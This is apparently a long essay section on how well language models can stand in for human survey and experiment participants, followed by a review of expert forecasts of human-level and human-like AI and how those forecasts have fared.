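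The *Nature* version of *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of the experiments, but its predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that were not yet public when it was trained. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well. On 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

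A high correlation shows that the model can rank effects, but not that it can estimate their size. If three leaflets shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though each prediction is five times too large. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the model systematically overestimated effects. Anthis and colleagues add that its predictions correlated poorly with the results of field experiments, and with differences in how an intervention affected men and women or different ethnic groups. A campaigner could therefore use such a model to choose the most promising of ten leaflets, but not to estimate how many votes that leaflet would win or to decide which version to send to whom.

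Predicting people's existing opinions seems to be harder than predicting which way a leaflet will shift them. If a model overstates support for a tax by 8 points whichever leaflet people read, the error disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's, but it remains in an opinion poll, which reports the average itself. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026), Morris, Leff and Enns came within about 2 points of real polls on approval of Donald Trump and on voting for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models did not help. Their firm, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result, but the pattern makes sense, because pollsters have asked about presidential approval so often that a model can reproduce the answer from its training text. Clients, however, are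 more likely to want simulated respondents for questions nobody has asked.

### Copies of particular people

Researchers who want to predict an individual need to tell the model much more about that person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer spend about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their life story and views on society. They put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The participants and their simulated versions took the same surveys, personality test and economic games.

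On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulations chose the same answer as the person they simulated 69 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81 per cent of their own answers. To account for this inconsistency, Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and got what they call a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

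This scaling is fairer than expecting a model to predict changes of mind, but a score of 0.85 does not mean that the simulation captures 85 per cent of a person. A model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71. Scores can also exceed 1. Suppose an undecided person has an 80 per cent chance of answering "yes" each time they are asked. Two of their answers will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always answers "yes" will match them 80 per cent of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 1.18 (0.8 ÷ 0.68).

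In 2026 Park and colleagues published new simulations of the same people, using Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, in place of GPT-4o. Simulations based on interviews alone were 69.4 per cent accurate, hardly more than before, although the researchers had removed 27 questions that were too similar to ones in the interview. Adding people's other survey answers raised accuracy by about three points. In a check on 200 participants, the combined simulations matched 73 per cent of people's answers, compared with 61 per cent for simulations based on demographics. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched 80 per cent of their own earlier answers. The interviews and survey answers therefore narrowed the 19-point gap between the demographic simulations and people's own consistency by 12 points.

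Other researchers call such simulations digital twins. The best-known public dataset for building them, Twin-2K-500, contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, preferences and background. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the first twins built from it had an accuracy of 0.72, or 0.88 after allowing for inconsistency in people's own answers. But these twins were tested mostly on well-known questions and experiments, which might have been in the model's training data.

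In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when its human answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83. They also measured how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people.

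| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model and the person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. They were somewhat better at telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. They also predicted averages poorly. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from ten real people.

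These results look much worse than Park's, partly because Park and Peng tested different things. Most of Park's headline figures concern attitudes that people tend to discuss in a long interview. Park and colleagues estimate that participants stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions in their interviews, and that the answers to another four in ten could be inferred. Peng's studies covered unfamiliar products, situations and texts. When Park's participants made choices in games for real money, the 2026 simulations predicted those choices no better than guessing the average for everybody, and interviews did not help.

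Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they got was 0.232, though a better model might still close the gap. Using Centaur as the base model made the twins worse. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer personality from what people write, and found that most predictions stayed close to what one would guess about anybody. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) suggests improving the twins by learning which of a person's past answers matter for each new question, instead of giving the model all of them.

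### Which failures have shrunk

The most consistent fault is that simulated answers vary too little. In Peng's study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Each twin's answers were also closer to those the model gave when it had no information about the person than to that person's own answers. Park and colleagues measured this and several other distortions in their 2026 simulations, and found that giving the model more information reduced most of them.

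| Measure | Real people | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Pull towards the choice that earns most in economic games | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.043 |

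The improvement came from better information about people, not from a newer model. When Park and colleagues used demographics alone, the older GPT-4o hardly narrowed the spread of answers. Further training on human answers also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for new studies came 36 per cent closer to the real distribution of answers. Park and colleagues trained a model on their participants' own answers and removed a median of 69 per cent of the distortion across eight measures, compared with 53.5 per cent when they put interviews and surveys in the prompt.

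The table's second row concerns flattened social groups. Real conservatives hold some liberal opinions and real liberals some conservative ones, but a model given someone's politics tends to assign them only the opinions typical of their side. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reports that studies of silicon samples have repeatedly found such stereotyping, and that the samples represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Richer descriptions of the people being simulated roughly halved this exaggeration, and Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to either side. But the simulated people's opinions were still more predictable from their politics than real people's are, so a party using them to look for voters it might win over would find too few.

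Sensitivity to wording is harder to assess. People usually ignore a typing error, but it can change a language model's answer. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, found that models also changed their choices in a game when the researchers translated the rules from English into Chinese or told the models to be "rational". In 2026 Park and colleagues tried several prompts on 64 of their participants and found no difference in accuracy. This is mildly encouraging, but two prompts can be equally accurate and still lead to different answers.

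In Gao's game, the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and get what they ask for. A player who asks for one less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39, and one who expects 19 should ask for 18. The number a player picks therefore suggests how many steps ahead they have thought. People typically choose 17, which is three steps down from 20.

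Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models in early 2024. Most of the models chose 19 or 20 nearly every time, and none produced the human mixture of choices. Describing 143 real Americans to the models didn't help. Centaur's choices were more varied but still unlike people's. GPT-4o matched the human pattern after training on the original players' choices and reasons, but that shows only that it could copy results from its training data. The models could almost never recite the rules of this game, but they could usually recite those of a more famous game that tests the same skill, and they had done well on that game in earlier studies. Some of those earlier successes may therefore have come from memory.

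Several of those models misunderstood the rules, which a current model is much less likely to do. But better reasoning has not made models play like people. Park's simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 leaned too far towards the choice that earns the most money, and interviews did not correct this (the table's last row). Peng's twins had knowledge their humans lacked, and did not reproduce some well-known human errors. For example, people tend to stick with a preselected option, but the twins showed this effect only in a classic published experiment and not in a new one. As developers make models more capable, they remove the mistakes that a model would have to make to stand in for a person.

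### Objections that do not depend on the scores

Some critics think silicon samples would be the wrong tool even if they scored better. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, a paper later retitled *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, sets out six errors behind the idea of replacing people:

| Fallacy | The mistake, according to Lin |
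|---|---|
| Token prediction as human intelligence | Treating a program that predicts text as if it had a mind shaped by a body, senses and a social life |
| The average human | Assuming that a model answers as a typical person would, when its makers train it to be more accurate and agreeable than one |
| Alignment as explanation | Concluding from matching answers that a model and a person think in the same way |
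| Anthropomorphism | Talking of a model's beliefs and feelings, and so expecting it to behave like something that has them |
| Identity essentialisation | Prompting with a label such as "Black woman" as if everyone it describes thought alike |
| Substitution | Using a model as the main source of evidence about people, when only people can show whether it is right |

Some of these objections matter less for a surrogate that only has to behave as people do. A pollster needs it to produce the right percentages, and it doesn't need a mind to do that. Lin also supports the first point by calling full replication of human cognition computationally intractable, which nobody has proved. The warnings about average humans and identity labels are claims about behaviour, and the tests above largely confirm them. Lin suggests richer descriptions as one remedy, and they have partly worked.

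The substitution problem is the hardest to avoid. To trust a silicon sample on a new question, researchers need to know that it matches people on that question, and they can find out only by asking people. Scientists can check a thermometer in one place and rely on it in another because its errors are much the same everywhere. Defenders can make a similar argument for silicon samples, but the errors in Verasight's simulations were up to seven times larger on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, so checking the simulations on presidential approval would have given false confidence.

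M. J. Crockett and Lisa Messeri (2026) make the related argument that simulated participants could create an "illusion of generalizability", in which researchers believe their findings apply more widely than they do. Supporters hope simulated participants will take psychology beyond the students and online volunteers who fill most of its experiments. But if a psychologist simulated farmers in fifty countries, the simulated farmer in Malawi might be based largely on what people elsewhere have written in English, and the study would have to use tasks that fit into a text prompt. If all fifty simulated countries gave similar results, the finding would look universal even though the psychologist had only tested one model fifty times. Park's encouraging figures can't show whether simulations are accurate across countries, because every participant was an American interviewed in English.

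Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, two of the researchers behind the claimed intractability proof, add an objection about explanation in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026). Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* reports their comparison with tide tables, which predicted high water long before anyone knew why tides happen. They also argue that nobody can automate theory-building, and that trying could leave psychologists stuck with existing ideas and without the skills to find new ones. Their claim that AI can never come close to human cognition depends on the disputed proof, but the tide-table point does not. Tide tables are still useful to sailors, though they became reliable because people kept measuring the sea.

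### Pilot studies and mixed samples

Many defenders of simulated participants want them to support research on people rather than replace it. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* describes researchers using language models to test assumptions, run cheap pilot studies and decide how many participants to recruit. Errors are acceptable in a pilot because a study with human participants follows. If a model ranks fifty possible messages well enough to put the best one in its top ten, researchers can test only those ten on people.

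Using simulations to decide how many people to recruit is riskier, because the number needed depends on the size of the effect. A common rule is that an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. For a true effect of 0.2, that is 400 people per group. If a simulation inflates the effect 4.9 times, as the best-informed ones did in Park's study, the rule gives 17 per group. An experiment that small would have less than one chance in ten of detecting the real effect, and the researchers might wrongly drop a good idea.

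Simulated answers can also make a human study more precise. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, regard replacing people as unreliable and study ways to use the model's predictions as an extra measurement. One simple version is

estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

where the second average covers only people who gave a real answer. Suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of a large simulated population would support the fuel tax. Among 500 real people from the same population, 52 per cent support it, but the model predicted 58 per cent for those same people. It is 6 points too high where the researchers can check it, so they subtract 6 from 60 and estimate support at 54 per cent. On average this removes the model's bias, however large, as long as the 500 are a random sample.

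The human respondents used to correct a model's errors also have to be real people. Pew describes how someone with five automated accounts could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month by using AI to fill in surveys that anyone can join. A sample recruited that way might already include AI-generated answers, and researchers would then be using one model's flawed answers to correct another's.

The savings from a mixed sample depend on how well the model predicts individuals. If predictions correlate with real answers at r and researchers weight the predictions optimally, n participants provide at most as much information as n/(1 − r²) participants would without them. For 1,000 participants, that limit is about 2,800 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 1,040 at 0.2, which is roughly the correlation Peng's twins achieved.

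## Expert forecasts and how they have fared

Most people who give dates for AI predict when machines will be able to do what people can do. Far fewer have said when a machine might think or behave as people do, and many forecasts don't make clear which they mean. Some informal interviews with researchers from 2011 to 2013 are useful because several of the researchers explained how they expected AI to arrive, and the earliest dates given have now passed.

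### Alexander Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members worried about advanced AI long before most people did. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints the email Kruel sent to researchers, in which he said that he was not a journalist and wanted to learn how academics saw the risks of AI. He asked them by what years they thought AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving, assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress.

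Kruel first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", and later about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. A reader objected that even this definition seemed to require a machine with the same balance of abilities as a person, so Kruel added "or better, perhaps unevenly". The objection was good, because a machine could overtake people at mathematics years before it matched them at engineering, and never have a human-like mix of abilities.

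The researchers' dates differed enormously. (Rohrer answered the first version of the question and the others a later one.)

| Researcher | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| Eray Ozkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
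| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

Loosemore, who taught at Wells College, regarded minds as complex systems. He thought it almost impossible to build a safe and working general AI unless its design followed the human cognitive system as closely as possible. His dates were therefore also a forecast for psychology, since engineers could not follow the human design until someone had worked it out.

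Korb, who taught Bayesian reasoning at Monash University in Australia, said little about why he chose such late dates, except that no project was near success. He expected machines to go on to outperform people overwhelmingly if engineers understood intelligence, but if they copied a brain from very fine recordings, he put the chance of the copy rapidly improving itself at about zero. Orseau also expected slow progress in improving an emulated brain. This makes sense, because people wouldn't know what to change in a copy they didn't understand.

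John Tromp, a computer scientist who studies the game of Go, expected computers to be good only at well-defined, specialised tasks for the rest of his life, which he estimated at about 40 years. He thought science and engineering require too much understanding of the real world and too much dealing with other people for computers to do them well. In 2010 he won a long-standing $1,000 bet by beating a Go program, but in early 2012 he lost a match to a stronger one.

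Pat Hayes, who with John McCarthy described one of the classic problems of AI in 1969, refused to give Kruel a date for human-level AI. He didn't think intelligence has a single level, because machines were already far better than people at some things and far worse at others. But he answered "never" if the question was about an accurate imitation of a human being, like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

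Hayes gave three reasons. He thought such a machine was probably close to impossible, though he didn't say why. He also thought it would be of little use, since HAL was so human that it had a nervous breakdown and wrecked its mission. He pointed out that a self-driving car should drive better than a person because it doesn't have a person's attention span and reaction time. Finally, he saw no need for an artificial person, because there are plenty of people already and an artificial one would be expensive. If Hayes is right about use and need, an artificial person might never be built even if it is possible, because nobody would pay for it.

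Kruel said he had no well-defined method for choosing whom to ask. He wrote to people who were famous or had many citations, people he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and people whom readers suggested. He published every answer he had permission to publish, but many researchers declined. One called speculation about AI a waste of time until somebody comparable to Newton or Einstein made a breakthrough. Another thought AI would gain human abilities one by one, so nobody could point to the moment when human-level AI appeared.

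The published dates therefore come mostly from people who believed the question had an answer, and some of Kruel's search terms would have led him to people already working on general AI. An average of their dates would not show what AI researchers as a whole believed. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, which readers can judge without knowing how typical they were.

### Cognitive scientists on the brain and on AI

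In *Will We Reverse-Engineer the Human Brain Within 50 Years?*, a Nautilus interview from about 2013, the psychologist Gary Marcus saw no reason in principle why this couldn't happen, but said that neuroscientists mostly knew where the brain does its computations, not how. He compared this to explaining American politics by saying that it all happens in the Capitol building. He also thought the problem was much harder than finding the structure of DNA, which is the same molecule in every cell, whereas every neuron works differently.

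In the same interview, Marcus imagined teaching a computer to do long division exactly as a person does. The computer would never forget to carry the 1, so it would do better than the person. His example shows that human-level and human-like performance can easily differ, even in a machine that copies the human method.

In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) considered three ways researchers might "solve" AI, which were building bigger and faster machines, using better learning algorithms and more data, or finding out how evolution built the human brain. He thought the third was the most likely to work. He argued that evolution gave people powerful innate assumptions that let them make sense of the world from very little data, and that work on big data was not bringing researchers closer to understanding those assumptions.

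By 2018 Marcus was less confident that brain science would come first. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he wrote that researchers might not be able to reverse engineer the brain for several decades, "possibly until AI itself gets better". AI might then help to decipher the brain, rather than the reverse. This doesn't quite contradict his earlier bet, because he still wanted engineers to borrow ideas from psychology, such as infants' understanding of space, time and objects. But he no longer expected them to wait for neuroscience, and he saw no need for a machine to replicate the human mind, which he called deeply error-prone.

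Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind more dramatically. When he began thinking about minds and machines, around 1960, one typing error could ruin a program. He thought it was possible to make something so rigid behave as fluidly as a person, but that it was hundreds of years away. In a June 2023 interview, he said that part of him expected machines to overtake people within five years, part of him expected it within twenty, and part of him had no idea. He found the prospect terrifying.

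Hofstadter attributed the change to a series of results he had not expected so soon. Programs beat the world's best players at chess and then Go, translated between languages, answered hard questions intelligibly and eventually wrote poetry. As late as 2022 he had published a scathing account of GPT-3's mistakes, so the 2023 models seem to have made a large difference to his view.

Hofstadter also concluded that the human mind might be less complex than he had supposed. He had expected deep thinking to require a network with loops, and was surprised that it could come from one whose signals travel in only one direction. But a language model does have a loop of a kind, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. And even if a simple network can write a good poem, people may write poems in a more complicated way. Hofstadter thought the new systems were very different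 from people, since they know far more and work far faster. His evidence is a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect a human-like mind sooner.

In Next Big Idea Club's *What AI Can Teach You About Your Brain*, which presents ideas from his 2026 book *The Laws of Thought*, Tom Griffiths recalls telling students that cognitive scientists had learned how to ask questions about the mind but were a long way from answers. He now believes that progress in AI is beginning to suggest some answers, and that we are closer than ever to a mathematical account of thought.

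Griffiths still sees a large gap between how people and machines learn. He estimates that reading aloud all the text used to train a chatbot would take tens of thousands of years, yet a child becomes fluent in under ten. At 150 words a minute, the 100 million words a child might hear while growing up would take about 460 days of continuous speech. Something in the brain must make up the difference. Finding it is one of his laboratory's main problems, but he doesn't say when anyone will solve it.

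Several of his colleagues also stress the differences between AI and people. Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI doesn't think or reason like humans, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik compares it unfavourably with children in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026). In an interview for Tubali's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that people have more in common with an octopus than with a language model, partly because of consciousness and what people are made of. In his view, a program would therefore not be humanlike even if it predicted every human choice.

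### Whether understanding has to come first

Loosemore's design rule and Marcus's 2015 bet both assume that people must understand a mind before they can build one. Michael Dyer, who worked on getting computers to understand language, gave Kruel another version of this premise. Dyer thought machines would have to have thoughts "in the way humans have thoughts" before they could dominate people.

Dietrich and colleagues defend the premise at greatest length. They think researchers who hope to build a machine as intelligent as a person and then take it apart to learn how people work have the order backwards. They concede that people made fire before they knew any chemistry, but say people first had to know that sticks burn and rocks don't.

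They trace the mistake to the years after the Second World War, when AI began and behaviourism was at its most influential. A behaviourist needs to specify only what a system does, not what goes on inside it. Early AI researchers also tended to think of logic as the best kind of thinking, so a machine that could prove theorems seemed close to having a mind.

Dietrich and colleagues concede more than they seem to intend in their comparison with fire. Someone who knows that sticks burn knows what works but not why, and engineers who train language models have a lot of this kind of knowledge. They know that bigger networks trained on more text usually predict better, and can estimate by how much, even though they can't say in advance what a network will learn. Nobody has shown that building a surrogate human would require deeper knowledge than that.

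Evolution is the clearest counterexample to the premise that replicating human cognition requires understanding it, since it produced human minds without understanding anything. But it is little help in predicting when engineers might do the same. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. The Frontier supercomputer, at 10¹⁸ operations per second, would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ years to do as many, which is more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. Engineers need shortcuts, and one of the best is to start from what people have already written.

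Machines trained on human writing now have two abilities that some theorists thought beyond explanation. Noam Chomsky wrote in 2006 that we were no closer than Descartes to understanding how people say new things that suit the occasion. Jerry Fodor thought that nobody had any idea how general reasoning works, and doubted that anyone ever would, because almost any belief may bear on any other. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, replies that language models now have both abilities, so at least one mechanism can produce them.

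Sripada argues that a working model gives researchers a much better starting point than they had with people alone, because they can inspect it, damage it, retrain it and compare it with others. He doesn't claim that building a system is the same as understanding it. He also thinks people and language models probably share some of the same principles, in which case explaining the models would explain much about people.

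This reverses the premise, much as Marcus had suggested in 2018. But Jonas and Kording could also inspect and damage every part of their microprocessor, and their methods still didn't reveal how it worked. Sripada's argument also depends heavily on people and language models sharing the same principles. If people speak and reason by other means, a complete explanation of a language model would apply only to the model. Chomsky and Fodor made predictions about understanding, so a machine that talks and reasons well doesn't refute them until somebody can explain how it does so.

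Both sides can draw on the history of neural networks, in which psychologists seem to have supplied useful ideas long before they understood the mind. Griffiths credits psychologists with several of the key advances, including the methods that let networks learn complex relationships. He also describes a computer scientist who built some of the first networks that could learn, then gave up because useful ones would have to be impractically large. But Dietrich and colleagues point out that the networks of the 1980s used a very simple model of the neuron from 1943 and took little from the neuroscience of their own time. They also say there is no convincing evidence that brains learn by back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts most artificial networks.

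Flight followed a similar course. The Wright brothers mostly stopped imitating birds, though they borrowed the idea of twisting the wing tips to steer. Building an artificial bird took longer. The German company Festo flew a robot modelled on a herring gull in 2011, more than a century after the Wrights' first flight. The robot flaps convincingly but doesn't reproduce how a gull makes decisions, so it can't be used to predict where one will nest.

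The premise is therefore false for human-level ability, at least on the many tasks trained machines already do well. It is doubtful for human-like behaviour, because Centaur predicts many human choices without a theory of them, although it fails in ways a theory might have prevented. It is most convincing when the aim is to match the mechanism of human thought, because engineers could not confirm that a trained network had matched it without knowing a good deal about how people think.

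### The forecasts against the record

Mathematics is one test of Tromp's forecast. In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's language model, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, working from the problems' ordinary wording and within the contestants' time limit. It scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Sripada cites the result as part of his evidence that systems based on language models now reason at a human level on complex tasks.

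More than half of Tromp's 40-year period remains, but his prediction that computers would handle only specialised tasks has already proved wrong, because models of this kind also write essays, translate and program. His reasoning has held up better, because an olympiad problem contains everything the solver needs to know, whereas a scientist may have to work out why an instrument is giving odd readings or persuade a colleague to share data.

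In 2015 Marcus wrote that no open-ended AI system could pass an eighth-grade science exam or write an essay good enough for a first-year university composition class. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI's Aristo program correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam. In a 2023 study by Steffen Herbold and colleagues, teachers graded essays on 90 topics and rated ChatGPT's above students' essays. Both programs relied on networks trained on large amounts of text, the approach Marcus had expected to fall short. He could still argue that neither program thinks, but that would imply that the exam and the essay were never good tests of thinking.

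Loosemore gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would be about as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming by 2025. Giulio Starace and colleagues at OpenAI tested part of this in *PaperBench* (2025) by having models reproduce recent machine-learning papers from scratch. The best model scored 21 per cent across 20 papers. On a set of three papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates scored 41 per cent after 48 hours of work, while the best model tested on that set scored 27 per cent. Models improved quickly after those tests in early 2025, but the gap makes it hard to believe that they became about as good as people in all four fields that year.

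Loosemore's miss should count heavily against him, though not conclusively, because even a perfect forecaster is wrong about one in ten of the things to which they give a 90 per cent chance. The loss that Binz and colleagues used to score Centaur, −ln(p), can score forecasters too. If such AI had not arrived by the end of 2025, then:

| Forecaster | Chance given to "not by the end of 2025" | Loss |
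|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | 10% | 2.30 |
| Ozkural | 90% | 0.11 |
| Korb | more than 90% | less than 0.11 |

Korb and Ozkural did almost equally well, although Korb put the 50 per cent date at 2200 and Ozkural put it at 2030. Anyone who always says that AI is far away will score well every year until it arrives, so Korb's success up to 2025 is almost no evidence for his 2200 date. Given the pace of progress since he answered, his 10 per cent chance by 2050 looks much too low for the abilities Kruel asked about.

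The forecasts can also be tested against progress in conversation. Dyer expected machines to beat people at science and programming well before they could understand language as people do. Tim Finin, another of Kruel's interviewees, gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance within 100 years, but said he would expect it within five years of a machine passing a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time.

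Finin might reply that five minutes is too short, and Dyer that a good chat doesn't require understanding. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who expected fluent conversation to come last. It also shows how separate ability is from human-likeness. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who uses slang, but only 36 per cent of the time without that instruction. The model's abilities were the same in both conditions, so only its manner can explain the difference.

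None of these results shows whether a machine has anything like a human mind. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) suggests measuring that separately, by how far a machine's constraints differ from a person's: what each can sense and do, how much energy and memory it has, and how fast it operates. Two systems with the same exam score could be far apart on this measure. Griffiths likewise traces what is distinctive about human intelligence to human limits, arguing on his laboratory's website that people learn from little data, economise on effort and cooperate because they have so little time, computing power and bandwidth. A machine that improves by using more of these resources could become less like a human mind even as its ability approaches human level.

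Hayes's "never" has therefore not been refuted. No exam result could refute it, and neither could a driverless car safer than any human driver, which he expected engineers to build. A five-minute chat is closer to what he had in mind, but an accurate simulacrum of a person would have to hold up for much longer.

### What surveys of experts ask

Surveys avoid some of the problems with Kruel's sample. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts and elsewhere surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI journals or conferences. They asked about the same future in two ways:

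| What the researchers had to date | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 |
| Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2037 | 2116 |

The researchers' 50 per cent dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation are 69 years apart. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. Researchers whose answers depend this much on wording and change this fast probably don't have a precise date in mind. The survey is better evidence that many of them take seriously the possibility of such machines within the next few decades.

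Like Nilsson's goal of machines that can do every paid job, both definitions concern ability, not human-likeness. The instructions excluded tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The survey also covered narrower achievements, one of which did involve imitation. Respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI could create a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. A machine could do this by reproducing the musician's style without reproducing how the musician thinks.

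Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues came closer to asking about a replica of the mind in *What Are Memories Made Of?* (2025), which surveyed 312 neuroscientists about brain emulation. The typical answer for when a human brain would be emulated was around 2125. The typical respondent also gave only about a 40 per cent chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to build an emulation. These forecasts cover only the copying route. Neither survey asked when a program will behave as people do across the whole of psychology, which is the goal of Centaur's builders, so there is no expert consensus to report on that question.

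### Who pays for human-like systems

Hayes's claim that nobody needs artificial people looks weaker than it did when he made it. There may be plenty of human beings, but few will answer a hundred questions by the next day for a few dollars, so psychologists and market researchers now pay for simulated participants. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* describes a study that cost $2,125 with language models and would have cost an estimated $375,000 with people.

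Even Hayes's own example, the driverless car, has created some demand for simulated human drivers. The car itself should not drive like a person, but developers test it in simulated traffic, where the other cars should. The test is of little use if every simulated driver is perfectly attentive and polite. In 2023 the driverless-car company Waymo set up a public competition for simulated road users and scored entries by how closely their movements matched those of real traffic.

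Other customers want companionship. In 2016, the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from a dead friend's text messages so that people who missed him could talk to something that sounded like him. Her company then launched Replika, an artificial companion that many users pay to subscribe to. When the company restricted romantic conversations in 2023, some users complained that their companions had lost their personalities.

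These markets don't show that anyone wants everything Hayes said they would not want. A pollster needs the right percentages, Waymo needs plausible driving, and a lonely customer may prefer a companion who is never tired or busy. According to Nautilus, nobody claims that simulated participants are exact replicas of human minds. Each buyer pays for likeness to humans in a few respects and would probably refuse to pay extra for the rest. A firm might buy a simulated bookkeeper that sometimes forgets to carry a digit to test its software, but it would not want that bookkeeper to do its accounts.

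An accurate replica might be less useful than a rough one. Dietrich and colleagues argue that a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death, so using it as an unpaid worker would be slavery. They expect the ethics committees that protect human research subjects to intervene well before anyone demonstrates such a machine. If they are right, psychologists would have to protect a perfect simulated participant's welfare as carefully as a person's, so they could not use it for experiments too distressing or exhausting to run on people. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop short of building a complete artificial person, so investment in human-like products may do little to bring one closer.
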